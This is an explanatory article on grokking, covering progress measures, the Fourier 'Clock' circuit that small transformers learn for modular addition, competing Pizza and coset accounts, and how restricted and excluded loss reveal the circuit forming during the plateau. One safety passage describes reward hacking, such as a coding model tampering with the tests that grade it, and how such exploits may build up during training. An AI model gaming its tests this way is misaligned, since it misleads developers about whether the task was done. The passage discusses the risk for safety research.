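# Hidden progress in grokking, and whether sudden generalization was gradual all along

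## What is grokking, and what would count as hidden progress?

Grokking is a pattern that sometimes appears in the training of neural networks. The network fits its training data early but does no better than chance on new data for a long time. Then, with no change to the training procedure, it starts to get new data right within a short stretch of further training. Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI first reported the pattern in *Grokking* (2022). They took the name from a verb that the novelist Robert Heinlein coined for understanding something so thoroughly that one becomes part of it.

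The networks are tiny and the tasks are mostly arithmetic, which appeals to researchers largely because they can examine a trained network and work out what it computes. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) did this for a network that adds numbers, and found that the network had been developing its method of addition for thousands of training steps before its performance on new data improved. This suggests that the sudden generalization may have been gradual all along.

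### Training, testing and scoring

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Much of the work on grokking uses modular addition, the task of computing a + b and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a clock face, for example, p is 12, so 11 + 2 = 1. Nanda and colleagues used p = 113, which gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and 113 possible answers.

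Before training starts, researchers split the questions at random into a training set, which they use to adjust the weights, and a test set (some papers call it a validation set), which they use only for checking. They need the test set because even a small network can have enough weights to store the training answers one by one. A network that memorizes this way answers the training questions perfectly but fails on the rest, which is called overfitting. Researchers usually stop training once test results begin to worsen.

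For each question, the network outputs 113 numbers called logits, one per possible answer, and its answer is the one with the highest logit. Accuracy is the share of questions the network answers correctly. Random guessing would score 1 in 113, a little under 1%. The margin is a finer measure, defined as the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones. The network is right exactly when the margin is positive, so accuracy does not change if the margin on a question gradually rises from −8 to −0.5.

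Training minimizes a different score, the loss. Raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total gives a probability for each answer, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 113 answers has a loss of ln 113, about 4.7. One that puts nearly all its probability on the right answer has a loss near zero, and one that gives the right answer a one-in-a-million chance has a loss of 13.8. Test loss can therefore climb far above the 4.7 of an even spread while test accuracy stays at chance, because the network puts high probability on wrong answers.

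Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. At each step it calculates, for every weight, which direction of change would reduce the training loss, and moves the weight slightly that way. Weight decay adds a small shrinkage to each step:

new weight = (1 − ηλ) × old weight − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and λ is the strength of the decay. Nanda and colleagues used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, with an optimizer called AdamW that also rescales the gradient for each weight. Each step therefore shrank every weight by a thousandth, so a weight with no gradient would have halved in about 700 steps. This shrinkage is why training can keep changing a network that already answers every training question correctly. The gradient fades as the training loss nears zero, but the shrinkage continues, and it favours whichever way of fitting the data needs smaller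 weights.

### The first report

Power and colleagues gave their networks tables of the form a ∘ b = c, where the operation was, for example, addition, subtraction or division modulo 97, a polynomial, or the composition of two permutations of five objects. They trained on part of each table and hid the rest, so the task resembled filling in a Sudoku. Each number was a separate abstract symbol, and nothing in the input indicated that 12 comes after 11, or that the symbols were numbers at all. The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, but a very small one, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that turn symbols into vectors.

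Their most dramatic run was division modulo 97 with half the table as training data. Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps, but test accuracy barely improved until step 100,000 and took close to 1,000,000 steps to catch up. Test loss rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000, which would have led most practitioners to stop training. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), they found the effect by accident when a team member went on vacation and forgot to switch off a run.

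The delay depended heavily on how much of the table was used for training. On the permutation task, with 25–30% of the table as training data, removing a further 1% lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%, while the time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With plentiful data, the training and test curves moved more or less together, so there was little delay.

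Weight decay helped more than anything else the team tried, cutting the data a network needed by more than half compared with most other changes. The team left it out of the million-step run to emphasize how late generalization can begin. But Nanda and colleagues could not get their networks to grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization, which limits a network's complexity. They cite an argument that an anomaly in the optimizer may sometimes have the same effect. In either case, weight decay helps explain particular runs but is not part of the definition of grokking.

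### One run to keep in mind

The main run of Nanda and colleagues is simpler than the division run, and its internal workings are the best understood. The network, a one-layer transformer, learns addition modulo 113. The training set is 30% of the 12,769 pairs, about 3,800, and the test set is the rest. Training lasts 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. Each epoch is also one step, because every gradient calculation uses the whole training set.

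Training accuracy reaches 100% early on, but test accuracy stays low until roughly epoch 10,000, then rises to nearly 100%. The long stretch between the two rises is the plateau. By the end, the test loss is about 0.00000024, compared with 4.7 for guessing. The same thing happened with all five random starting points the team plotted.

The start and end points of the delay are conventions. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures the delay from the first epoch with 99% training accuracy to the first with 98% accuracy on held-out data, and treats a delay of zero as ordinary learning.

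Grokking is not typical of neural networks. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained over a thousand small models on a simple task with strings of 1s and 0s. With too little weight decay, the models never got past memorizing. With more they grokked, with still more they generalized straight away, and with too much they learned nothing. The random start also matters. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, ran 1,000 random starts of a task in which the network must tell whether two numbers have the same parity (both odd or both even). Only 177 ended with test accuracy of 95% or better, and only 105 showed a long plateau followed by a sharp rise. Grokking was much more reliable on modular addition, where it occurred in all 16 of their runs.

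Researchers disagree about whether grokking happens outside such toy settings. Pearce and colleagues mention cases with images, text and tabular data, within certain ranges of training settings. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic scenarios have failed, and that researchers have had to induce it artificially in other kinds of data, for instance by starting from greatly inflated weights. The sceptical view seems safer for standard grokking. That limits how widely lessons from these networks apply, but the networks are still just as useful to dissect.

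### What makes something a progress measure

If test accuracy stays flat for ten thousand epochs, the network may not be changing in any relevant way, or it may be changing a great deal in ways that don't affect accuracy. Telling these apart requires some other quantity, computed from the network during the plateau.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, introduced the term "progress measure" for such a quantity while studying networks whose learning curves on a different puzzle also stay flat and then drop. They define it as a single number that depends on the current state of training, chiefly the weights, and helps predict how long the network still needs. Formally, a number ρ is a progress measure if it is not statistically independent of the remaining time t* − t, where t is the current step and t* is the step at which the network succeeds.

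The definition helps test whether training searches blindly for the answer, which Barak and colleagues wanted to rule out. A blind search would be like rolling a die until a six comes up. The expected remaining wait is the same however many rolls have gone by, and nothing about the current state helps predict when the six will come. Such a process would have no progress measure, so finding one is evidence against blind search.

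The definition is a weak test for anything beyond predicting the remaining time, and they were open about this. For example, a procedure might check a fixed list of candidate answers in order until it finds the right one. Its position on the list, which is just a count of the steps taken, predicts the remaining time perfectly and so qualifies as a progress measure, even though none of the rejected candidates is a partial version of the answer.

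Nanda and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring progress measures to come before the sudden change, vary more smoothly than it does, and be causally linked to it. They give the loss of large language models as an example that doesn't qualify, because it decreases smoothly with model size but doesn't explain why scores on many benchmarks jump.

The causal condition separates a progress measure from the many curves that happen to rise early. Lin and Wang tracked how far the weights had moved from their starting values, a measure closely related to one that Barak and colleagues had used successfully. On the odd-or-even task, this distance rose early in training and levelled off long before the network generalized, so during the plateau it gave no indication of when, or whether, test accuracy would rise. The same sort of measure can therefore be informative on one task and not on another.

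*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) examines two properties of networks in grokking experiments. Neural collapse, the bunching together of a network's internal representations of examples that share an answer, begins before generalization does, but the paper concludes that generalization does not require it. Generalization does require flatness, according to the paper, but flatness, which is roughly the insensitivity of the loss to small changes in the weights, shifts sharply only at about the time generalization begins. Neither property is both early and necessary, so neither would serve as a progress measure in the stricter sense.

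Researchers mostly establish the causal link by working backwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of research on the internals of AI models, notes that they typically derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism at the end of training, then apply it to saved copies of the network from earlier on. According to the review, grokking is the controlled setting in which this method has been demonstrated most completely. A measure derived this way can show that progress was under way during the plateau, but nobody could have computed it at the time. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that even with their measures, they could not predict when the jump would come.

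### Two readings of the jump

On the leap reading, training settles into the memorizing solution, stays there, and then jumps to a distant solution that happens to generalize. The learning curves seem at first to support this. Beren Millidge's *Grokking Grokking* (2022), an early commentary, describes a "sudden phase change" and openly speculates that training moves at random until it reaches a good region. On the gradual reading, the network approaches its final solution throughout the plateau, but accuracy doesn't measure that progress. Nanda told Quanta Magazine, "It's possible for things that seem sudden to actually be gradual under the surface."

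The readings make different predictions about the plateau. If training jumps to the final solution, we should find little of that solution's components halfway through the plateau. If training approaches it gradually, the components should be present and growing stronger, and should already partly solve the task when isolated. However, a network could move far from its early solution in small steps, so evidence of small steps would not show that the final solution was close to the early one.

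For AI safety, which reading is right affects whether it is useful to inspect a model partway through training. According to *Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a check on a half-trained model probably holds for the finished one if structures that form early tend to persist. But if "grokking-like phase transitions" wipe them out, a safety property can look stable until late in training and then disappear. The post takes no position on which is the case.

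The worry is sharpest in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a scoring rule assigns each attempt a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more common. Reward hacking is earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task, as when a coding model tampers with the tests that grade its program. *SimHack* (2026) warns that a model that hardly ever does this at the start of training may discover an exploit and amplify it rapidly. Developers might catch an exploit before it shows in behaviour if it builds up inside the model the way the addition machinery did. If exploits instead appear suddenly, finding none in today's model is poor evidence about next week's.

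## What does a network compute once it has grokked modular addition?

Researchers need to know the network's final solution before they can look for parts of it during the plateau. Nanda and colleagues worked it out from the weights of their finished network. During training, the network had learned to represent numbers as positions on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and to add them by adding angles. It uses several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, and its answer is the number with the highest combined score across all of them.

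### The steps of the Fourier circuit

Each circle has a frequency k, a whole number that sets how far apart consecutive numbers are. The number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. With k = 1, the numbers from 0 to p − 1 go round the circle once in their usual order, and with k = 2 they go round twice. Adding p to a number adds k full turns, so numbers with the same remainder after division by p share the same point. The network works with the point's horizontal and vertical positions, cos(wa) and sin(wa), instead of the angle.

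1. The network looks up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). These come from its embedding, a table that turns each input symbol into a list of 128 numbers.
2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of the sum:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. It scores every candidate answer c:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)
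   A cosine is never larger than 1, and this one equals 1 when c is the right answer.
4. It repeats this for each of its frequencies and adds up the scores, giving each frequency some weight. The total is the logit for c.

Step 3 is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that it can store in its weights. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies something that depends on a by something that depends on b, and most of a network only computes weighted sums.

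A transformer can produce such products in two places. The first is the attention layer, where each of four "heads" takes a weighted average of the vectors for a and b. The weights also depend on a and b, so the result contains products. In this network, two heads compute the products for frequencies 35 and 52, and the other two mostly make the waves larger. The second place is a layer of 512 neurons after attention. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The graph of this rule, called ReLU, is a straight line with a bend in it, and the bend is enough to create products.

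The computation depends little on the exact shape of the activation function. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network without attention to add modulo 23, then replaced ReLU in the trained network with other functions. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4%, which is chance for 23 answers, with x or x³. The square is the clearest example of how an activation function can multiply cosines, since (cos(wa) + cos(wb))² contains the term 2 cos(wa) cos(wb).

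### Adding 5 and 4 modulo 7

The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2. With k = 1, w is 2π/7, or about 51.4 degrees, which puts 5 at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7 degrees. Step 1 gives

cos(5w) = −0.223, sin(5w) = −0.975, cos(4w) = −0.901, sin(4w) = −0.434.

Step 2 gives

cos(9w) = (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) ≈ −0.22
sin(9w) = (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) ≈ 0.975.

That is the position of the number 2, at 102.9 degrees. In step 3, the candidate 2 therefore scores (−0.223)² + (0.975)² = 1. The candidate 3 sits one place further round, at (−0.901, 0.434), and scores (−0.223)(−0.901) + (0.975)(0.434) ≈ 0.62. The full set of scores, with more frequencies added in, looks like this:

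| Candidate c | k = 1 only | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| **2 (right)** | **1.00** | **2.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |
| Margin | 0.38 | 1.60 | 3.50 |

One frequency is enough to get the answer right, but the neighbours 1 and 3 score nearly as well. Adding k = 2 raises the margin to 1.60, because 1 and 3 sit further from 2 on that circle and score −0.22 there. Doubling the weight on the first circle would have raised it only to 0.75. With all three frequencies, every wrong answer scores −0.5. There are no others to add, because k and 7 − k give the same cosines.

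With p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, but a single one barely separates the correct answer from the others. The correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.9985, a margin of about 0.0015. A network with one frequency would have to multiply its scores by about 6,500 to get a margin of 10, and weight decay penalizes the large weights this would require.

Nanda and colleagues show how some frequencies in their network give low scores to wrong answers that others score highly. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 on frequency 14, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one less than the modulus, 113, but it scores −0.990 on frequency 35. An answer that is off by 16 scores highly on both (0.994 and 0.961), but −0.65 on frequency 52. If all five frequencies counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, so multiplying the scores by a little over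 4 would be enough for a margin of 10.

### The evidence from the trained network

Nanda and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform to the network's embedding, which splits its numbers into waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 frequencies had substantial amplitude. The later layers made significant use of five of these, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which are the network's key frequencies.

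They then checked each step of the algorithm against the weights. The table of weights from the 512 neurons to the 113 logits should contain only the sines and cosines of the key frequencies, and it does, apart from a leftover of under 0.55% of its size. Those weights should pick up cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) from the neurons. Across the ten cases (a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies), these formulas explain between 93% and 98% of the variance in what the weights pick up. Most neurons depend mainly on one frequency. For 433 of the 512, sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency explain over 85% of the variance in the neuron's output. Finally, the formula in step 4, with five adjustable weights, explains 95% of the variance in the full set of 113 × 113 × 113 logits, about 1.4 million.

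A good fit does not prove that the network depends on what the formula describes, so the team also removed parts of the network and compared the resulting test loss with the intact network's 0.00000024.

- Replacing the 433 neurons with their single-frequency formulas raised the loss by 3%.
- Deleting the ten key directions from the neurons' output raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing.
- Deleting everything except the key frequencies from the logits lowered it by 70%, to 0.00000007.

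The drop in the loss is the strongest evidence that the network adds using the Fourier circuit. If the circuit were only part of the method, deleting everything else should have raised the loss, so the deleted parts were mostly noise. Applying the same two kinds of deletion to saved copies of the network from earlier in training gives the team's progress measures, excluded loss and restricted loss.

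Most of this analysis concerns one network, but the main results held in four others that differed only in their random starting point. Deleting the key frequencies in those four gave losses between 6.5 and 11, and deleting every other frequency cut the loss to less than a third of its original value. Each of the four used three or four key frequencies, and no frequency was key in all five networks. A researcher therefore has to inspect a trained network to learn which frequencies it uses.

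The team found some version of the algorithm in every network that trained with weight decay and generalized, including networks with two layers and networks that added modulo 53 or 109. The step 4 formula sometimes fit less well, though. It explained 84–92% of the variance in the logits for five two-layer networks, and only 64% for a network trained on 80% of the pairs.

### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that small changes to the network can lead to a different algorithm. They called the algorithm described above the Clock. When they trained networks to add modulo 59 with the attention weights fixed, so that attention could no longer multiply, they found a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

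The Pizza starts with the same circles but takes the midpoint between the positions of a and b, which requires only addition. By a standard identity,

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2),

and the same holds for the sines. The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2, half the angle of the sum, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. All pairs with the same sum lie along the same line, and the regions nearest to each line look like slices of a pizza. To double the angle, the network can use absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The score for candidate c comes out as

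|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. The factor is a weakness because it shrinks the score when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour dial, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8, so both midpoints fall at the centre and can't distinguish the sums, 8 and 10. In the example modulo 7 with k = 1, the right answer to 5 + 4 scores 0.90, but the right answer to 5 + 2 scores only 0.22. On the k = 2 circle, 5 and 2 are neighbours and the factor goes back up to 0.90, so a Pizza network needs several frequencies for this reason too. When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network down to a single circle, it got 33% of questions right. With three circles it got 91%, while a Clock network with three got 100%.

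There is good evidence that the networks with fixed attention used the Pizza. On each of the three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. When the team gradually restored ordinary attention, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched.

Zhong and colleagues also found networks that used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained had clearly circular embeddings, and the share was around 10% among deeper ones. Some of the rest placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. Their test for circularity was strict (a score of at least 99.5% over the four largest components of the embedding), so the remainder probably includes networks that were nearly circular. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites this study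 and six others for the view that circular structure appears reliably in modular addition. That fairly describes the typical result but leaves out these exceptions.

Later work casts doubt on the distinction between Clock and Pizza networks. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied 703 trained networks, along with the Clock and Pizza models that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both the supposed Clock networks and the Pizza networks, the pre-ReLU inputs to the neurons for each frequency formed a flat disc, as the midpoints do in the Pizza. Two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation. The researchers concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

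On this account, the product in step 2 comes mainly from the neurons and not from attention. This doesn't contradict Nanda and colleagues, who described their neurons with formulas that contain products. They fitted the neurons' outputs, after the activation function, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues studied the inputs. The activation function can turn sums of waves into products.

The outputs of some networks still look like a Clock. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied the measure that Zhong and colleagues considered decisive, which is close to 1 when the score of the right answer does not depend on a − b and low when it does. Zhong and colleagues put the boundary at 0.6. The networks in the newer study, all trained to add modulo 31, scored between 0.976 and 0.990. The study also tested how well a good fit distinguishes a Clock from a Pizza. On artificial data from a perfect Pizza,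 the Clock's waves still explained 81% of the variance. By that standard, the 95% fit in the main network of Nanda and colleagues is too high for a pure Pizza, and the 64% fit in their network with 80% of the data is weak evidence either way.

The dispute is mostly about where the multiplication happens. Both sides agree that the network represents numbers on circles, that networks of this kind use a small set of frequencies, and that the score peaks where c = a + b. The deletions that Nanda and colleagues made to the logits depend only on these points of agreement, so the dispute has little effect on the progress measures built from those deletions.

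### Does the same idea extend beyond addition?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the Fourier circuit is one case of a general method. They studied groups, which are collections with a rule for combining any two members into a third, subject to a few conditions. The numbers 0 to 112 with modular addition form a group, and so do the 120 ways of shuffling five objects, where combining means doing one shuffle after another.

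Mathematicians can represent a group by matrices, which are square grids of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices matches combining the two elements. For modular addition the matrix of a number is a rotation by its angle:

ρ(a) = [cos(wa), −sin(wa); sin(wa), cos(wa)].

In the proposed method, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c, and sums the diagonal entries. The sum is largest when c is the right answer. For rotations it equals 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), as in step 3. On the shuffles of five objects, two such representations explained 85% of the variance in a network's logits, and keeping only those two cut the test loss by 70%.

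Chughtai and colleagues then trained networks on several groups to test universality, the idea that they all learn the same thing. The results supported only a weak form, in which the circuits come from one family but the choice within it is arbitrary, and not a strong form, in which similar training always leads to the same circuits. Which representations a network learned, how many, and in what order all varied with the random initialization, much as the key frequencies do in addition.

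Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on shuffles with the same set-up and came to a different conclusion. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from the trivial case of tracking whether a shuffle is even or odd. Instead, they found neurons that responded to cosets, which are families of related shuffles, such as all those that send object 1 to place 5. A neuron for a family gets one number from each of the two shuffles being combined, and these cancel to exactly zero when the combined shuffle belongs to the family. With enough such neurons, the network can identify the combined shuffle by its families. Over 99% of the neurons in 228 trained networks showed some concentration on cosets, and for most of them it was almost perfect.

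They also explained why the earlier evidence had looked convincing. The number of families two shuffles share correlates with the matrix total, so the fit to the logits supports both accounts equally. To separate them, the team replaced ReLU with the absolute value in the finished networks. A coset neuron only has to distinguish zero from non-zero, and the absolute value does that better than ReLU. The loss fell from about 0.000002 to less than a trillionth, which there is no reason to expect under the matrix account. The coset account therefore looks better for shuffles. Much of the evidence about modular addition also consists of a formula that fits the outputs closely, and such a formula can still be wrong about how the network computes them.

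McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, tried to fit all of this under one description, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets one recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition (3, 10, 17 and so on) form one coset, those that meet the second (10, 23, 36 and so on) form another, and only 10 is in both.

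A prime such as 113 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so there are no exact cosets of this sort. But a neuron tuned to one frequency is active only when the answer falls in a certain stretch of that frequency's circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a stretch. The numbers come in a different order on each circle, so the stretches have few numbers in common, and adding the scores picks out the number that fits best. On this view, Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same plan, and the coset neurons for shuffles are closely related.

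The description makes a prediction about how many frequencies a network needs. For a modulus n and m frequencies chosen at random, the margin exceeds a fraction δ of the right answer's score, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 113, four frequencies give at least even odds of reaching a margin of a tenth of the score, and six give 90%. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues trained Clock, Pizza and plain networks on moduli spanning several orders of magnitude, and the number of frequencies the networks learned closely followed a logarithmic curve. Solutions with one frequency exist, but they have poor margins and rarely appeared.

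Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding are a large exception, because they learn every available frequency. In the network of He and colleagues, which was of this type, the 512 neurons together covered all 11 frequencies for p = 23. He and colleagues also proved that, in an idealized case with a squaring function in place of ReLU, the output of such a network has one tall peak at the right answer and two false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. The false peaks come from the same dependence on a − b that weakens the Pizza. For 5 + 4, the output would be highest at 9, with smaller peaks at 10 and 8.

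Adding an embedding or a second layer makes a network use only a handful of frequencies instead of all of them, and McCracken and colleagues say they do not know why. Their claim of universality rests on modular addition and on other researchers' results for shuffles. They expect it to hold for the many groups in between, but had not tested any.

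## How was the Fourier circuit shown to form before test accuracy rose?

Nanda and colleagues calculated restricted loss and excluded loss for checkpoints saved during training. The results showed that the network was using the Fourier circuit thousands of epochs before test accuracy rose.

### Restricted and excluded loss

For each candidate answer, the network's logits form a 113 × 113 table, with a row for each value of a and a column for each value of b. A two-dimensional Fourier transform rewrites this table as a sum of 12,769 components: a constant, waves in a, waves in b, and products of the two. The transform is reversible, so the team could set chosen components to zero, convert the rest back into logits and recalculate the loss.

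Restricted loss is the loss after keeping only the constant component and 20 others. The 20 are the products of sines and cosines that make up cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), four for each key frequency. Excluded loss is the loss after deleting the key frequencies and keeping everything else.

Restricted loss measures how well the Fourier circuit alone solves the task. It covers all pairs because the circuit treats a pair the same way whether or not the network trained on it. Memorized answers should barely affect restricted loss, because arbitrary answers should spread across all 12,769 components, and 20 of them would hold only about 0.16% of the total.

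Excluded loss is computed only on the training pairs, where the network can get the right answer from either the memorizing solution or the circuit. Deleting the circuit therefore shows how much the network relies on it. On test pairs the memorizing solution doesn't help, so the loss without the circuit would be high at every stage.

As a simplified example of how the two losses move, suppose the margin on every training question is 12 and the 112 wrong answers are tied. The ordinary loss is then ln(1 + 112e⁻¹²), or about 0.0007.

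| Margin from memorizing solution | Margin from Fourier circuit | Ordinary loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.0007 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 12 | 0.0007 | 4.7 | 0.0007 |

The training loss is the same in every row, even though the network has completely changed how it gets the answer.

The team also tracked two simpler quantities, the sum of the squares of all the weights and the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the strength of the network's weights is divided among frequencies. It is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 if a few have nearly all the strength. For example, it would be 0.91 if five of 56 frequencies were equally strong and the others had no strength. The team calculated it for the embedding and for the weights from the neurons to the logits.

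### The three phases of the main run

The curves divide the run into three phases, after which the network is stable.

| | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls quickly | flat and low | low |
| Test loss | high | flat and high | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
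| Gini coefficient | nearly flat | little change | rises sharply |

During memorization, excluded loss falls along with training loss. Deleting the key frequencies doesn't affect how well the network answers the training questions, so it must be answering them some other way. Restricted loss is high because the key frequencies alone can't yet solve the task, which supports the same conclusion.

Circuit formation takes up most of the plateau. The network keeps answering the training questions correctly, but excluded loss climbs, so its correct answers depend increasingly on the Fourier circuit. Restricted loss starts to fall, and the sum of squared weights falls smoothly, which led the team to suggest that weight decay drives the change.

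Two other measurements support this account. The team measured each saved copy's accuracy using only the five key frequencies, and this accuracy improved before that of the intact network. They also fitted the logits with the five cosines from the final scoring formula, and the size of each cosine grew during training.

Test accuracy jumps at around epoch 10,000, during cleanup, after the circuit has formed. Excluded loss has levelled off by then, so the network's reliance on the circuit is no longer growing much. The larger change is in the memorizing solution. The sum of squared weights drops sharply and the Gini coefficient rises steeply, as one would expect if weight decay is removing weights that stored individual answers and were spread over many frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues describe the memorizing solution as noise that had been holding back the general one.

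### What the curves leave open

Restricted and excluded loss both depend on knowing the final key frequencies. The team partly avoided this by calculating excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value, and the curves looked broadly similar. This version still requires knowing that the solution will be made of frequencies.

Restricted loss starts to fall well before test loss does, but its slope changes when grokking begins. The isolated circuit therefore improves less smoothly than the phrase "gradual progress" suggests, and some of the suddenness remains in the measure.

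The Gini coefficient, which measures sparsity, rises sharply only during cleanup, so it gives almost no early sign of generalization. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports something similar: its measure of how many frequencies dominate changes along with the late improvement in test accuracy. Pearce and colleagues trained a 24-neuron network to add modulo 67, and its weights looked noisy until periodic patterns appeared as test accuracy rose. A researcher looking for a clean frequency pattern in the weights could easily have concluded that nothing was happening during the plateau.

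Sparsity isn't necessary for generalization either. Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. With a moderate dropout rate, the networks still grokked and reached about 99.6% test accuracy or higher, but the Gini coefficients of their embeddings were only 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 in the networks trained with weight decay.

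### Replications

The three phases also appeared in all four other runs, which differed from the main one only in their random initialization. Memorization was complete by about epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but the later phases came at different times. In each run, restricted loss began falling before test loss, and sparsity rose slowly until cleanup, then quickly.

Changing the set-up gave more mixed results:

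- **Modulus 109.** The networks behaved just like those in the main run.
- **Modulus 53.** The networks never generalized at the original weight decay, but they grokked when the team made it five times stronger.
- **Modulus 401.** The networks generalized immediately at all six strengths of weight decay, so there was no plateau to examine. The same happened at modulus 113 with 60% or more of the pairs as training data.
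- **Two layers.** Excluded loss rose fairly smoothly before grokking in the network the team plotted, although instabilities in the optimizer complicated these runs.
- **No weight decay.** The network didn't grok and excluded loss didn't rise.

Excluded loss stayed low in a network that never generalized, which suggests that the circuit never formed there. Long training alone therefore does not make excluded loss rise.

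He and colleagues saw similar stages in networks without attention, with a memorization phase followed by two phases of generalization. They also found that several frequencies compete within each neuron during training. *Grokking Can Be Steered* repeated the deletion test on finished networks and added a control that Nanda and colleagues did not use. It ranked the input frequencies by their strength in the first layer of weights, then compared removing the top ones with removing the same number chosen at random. The networks relied on a small set of frequencies, but a test on finished networks can't show when that reliance began.

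In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) found signs of the solution even earlier, at memorization. The networks had a single layer of 256 neurons and learned addition modulo 97. Swaroop saved a copy when training accuracy first reached 99%, while accuracy on the held-out pairs was zero. For each neuron, Swaroop recorded the strongest frequency and the phases (starting points) of three waves, one each in the weights for a, the weights for b and the output weights. Swaroop then built a new network from ideal waves, keeping only those frequencies and phases from the saved copy.

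The rebuilt network got 85% of the held-out pairs right, averaged over 15 random starts. The same procedure applied to random weights got about 1%, the chance rate, so the information must have come from the trained network. In the finished networks, the output phase of each neuron with a clear frequency was almost exactly the sum of its two input phases, as adding angles requires.

Swaroop's result seems to conflict with the main run of Nanda and colleagues, where the key frequencies contributed nothing noticeable during memorization. But Swaroop's procedure gives every neuron's wave the same strength, which amplifies waves that are too weak to affect the network's own answers. When the rebuilt networks instead kept the strengths and offsets that the network had learned, their accuracy fell from 67–86% to 37–63% across training sets with different amounts of label error. Restricted loss,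 by contrast, keeps each wave at its learned strength. The two results are compatible if the right frequencies and phases are present early but only gradually become strong enough to matter.

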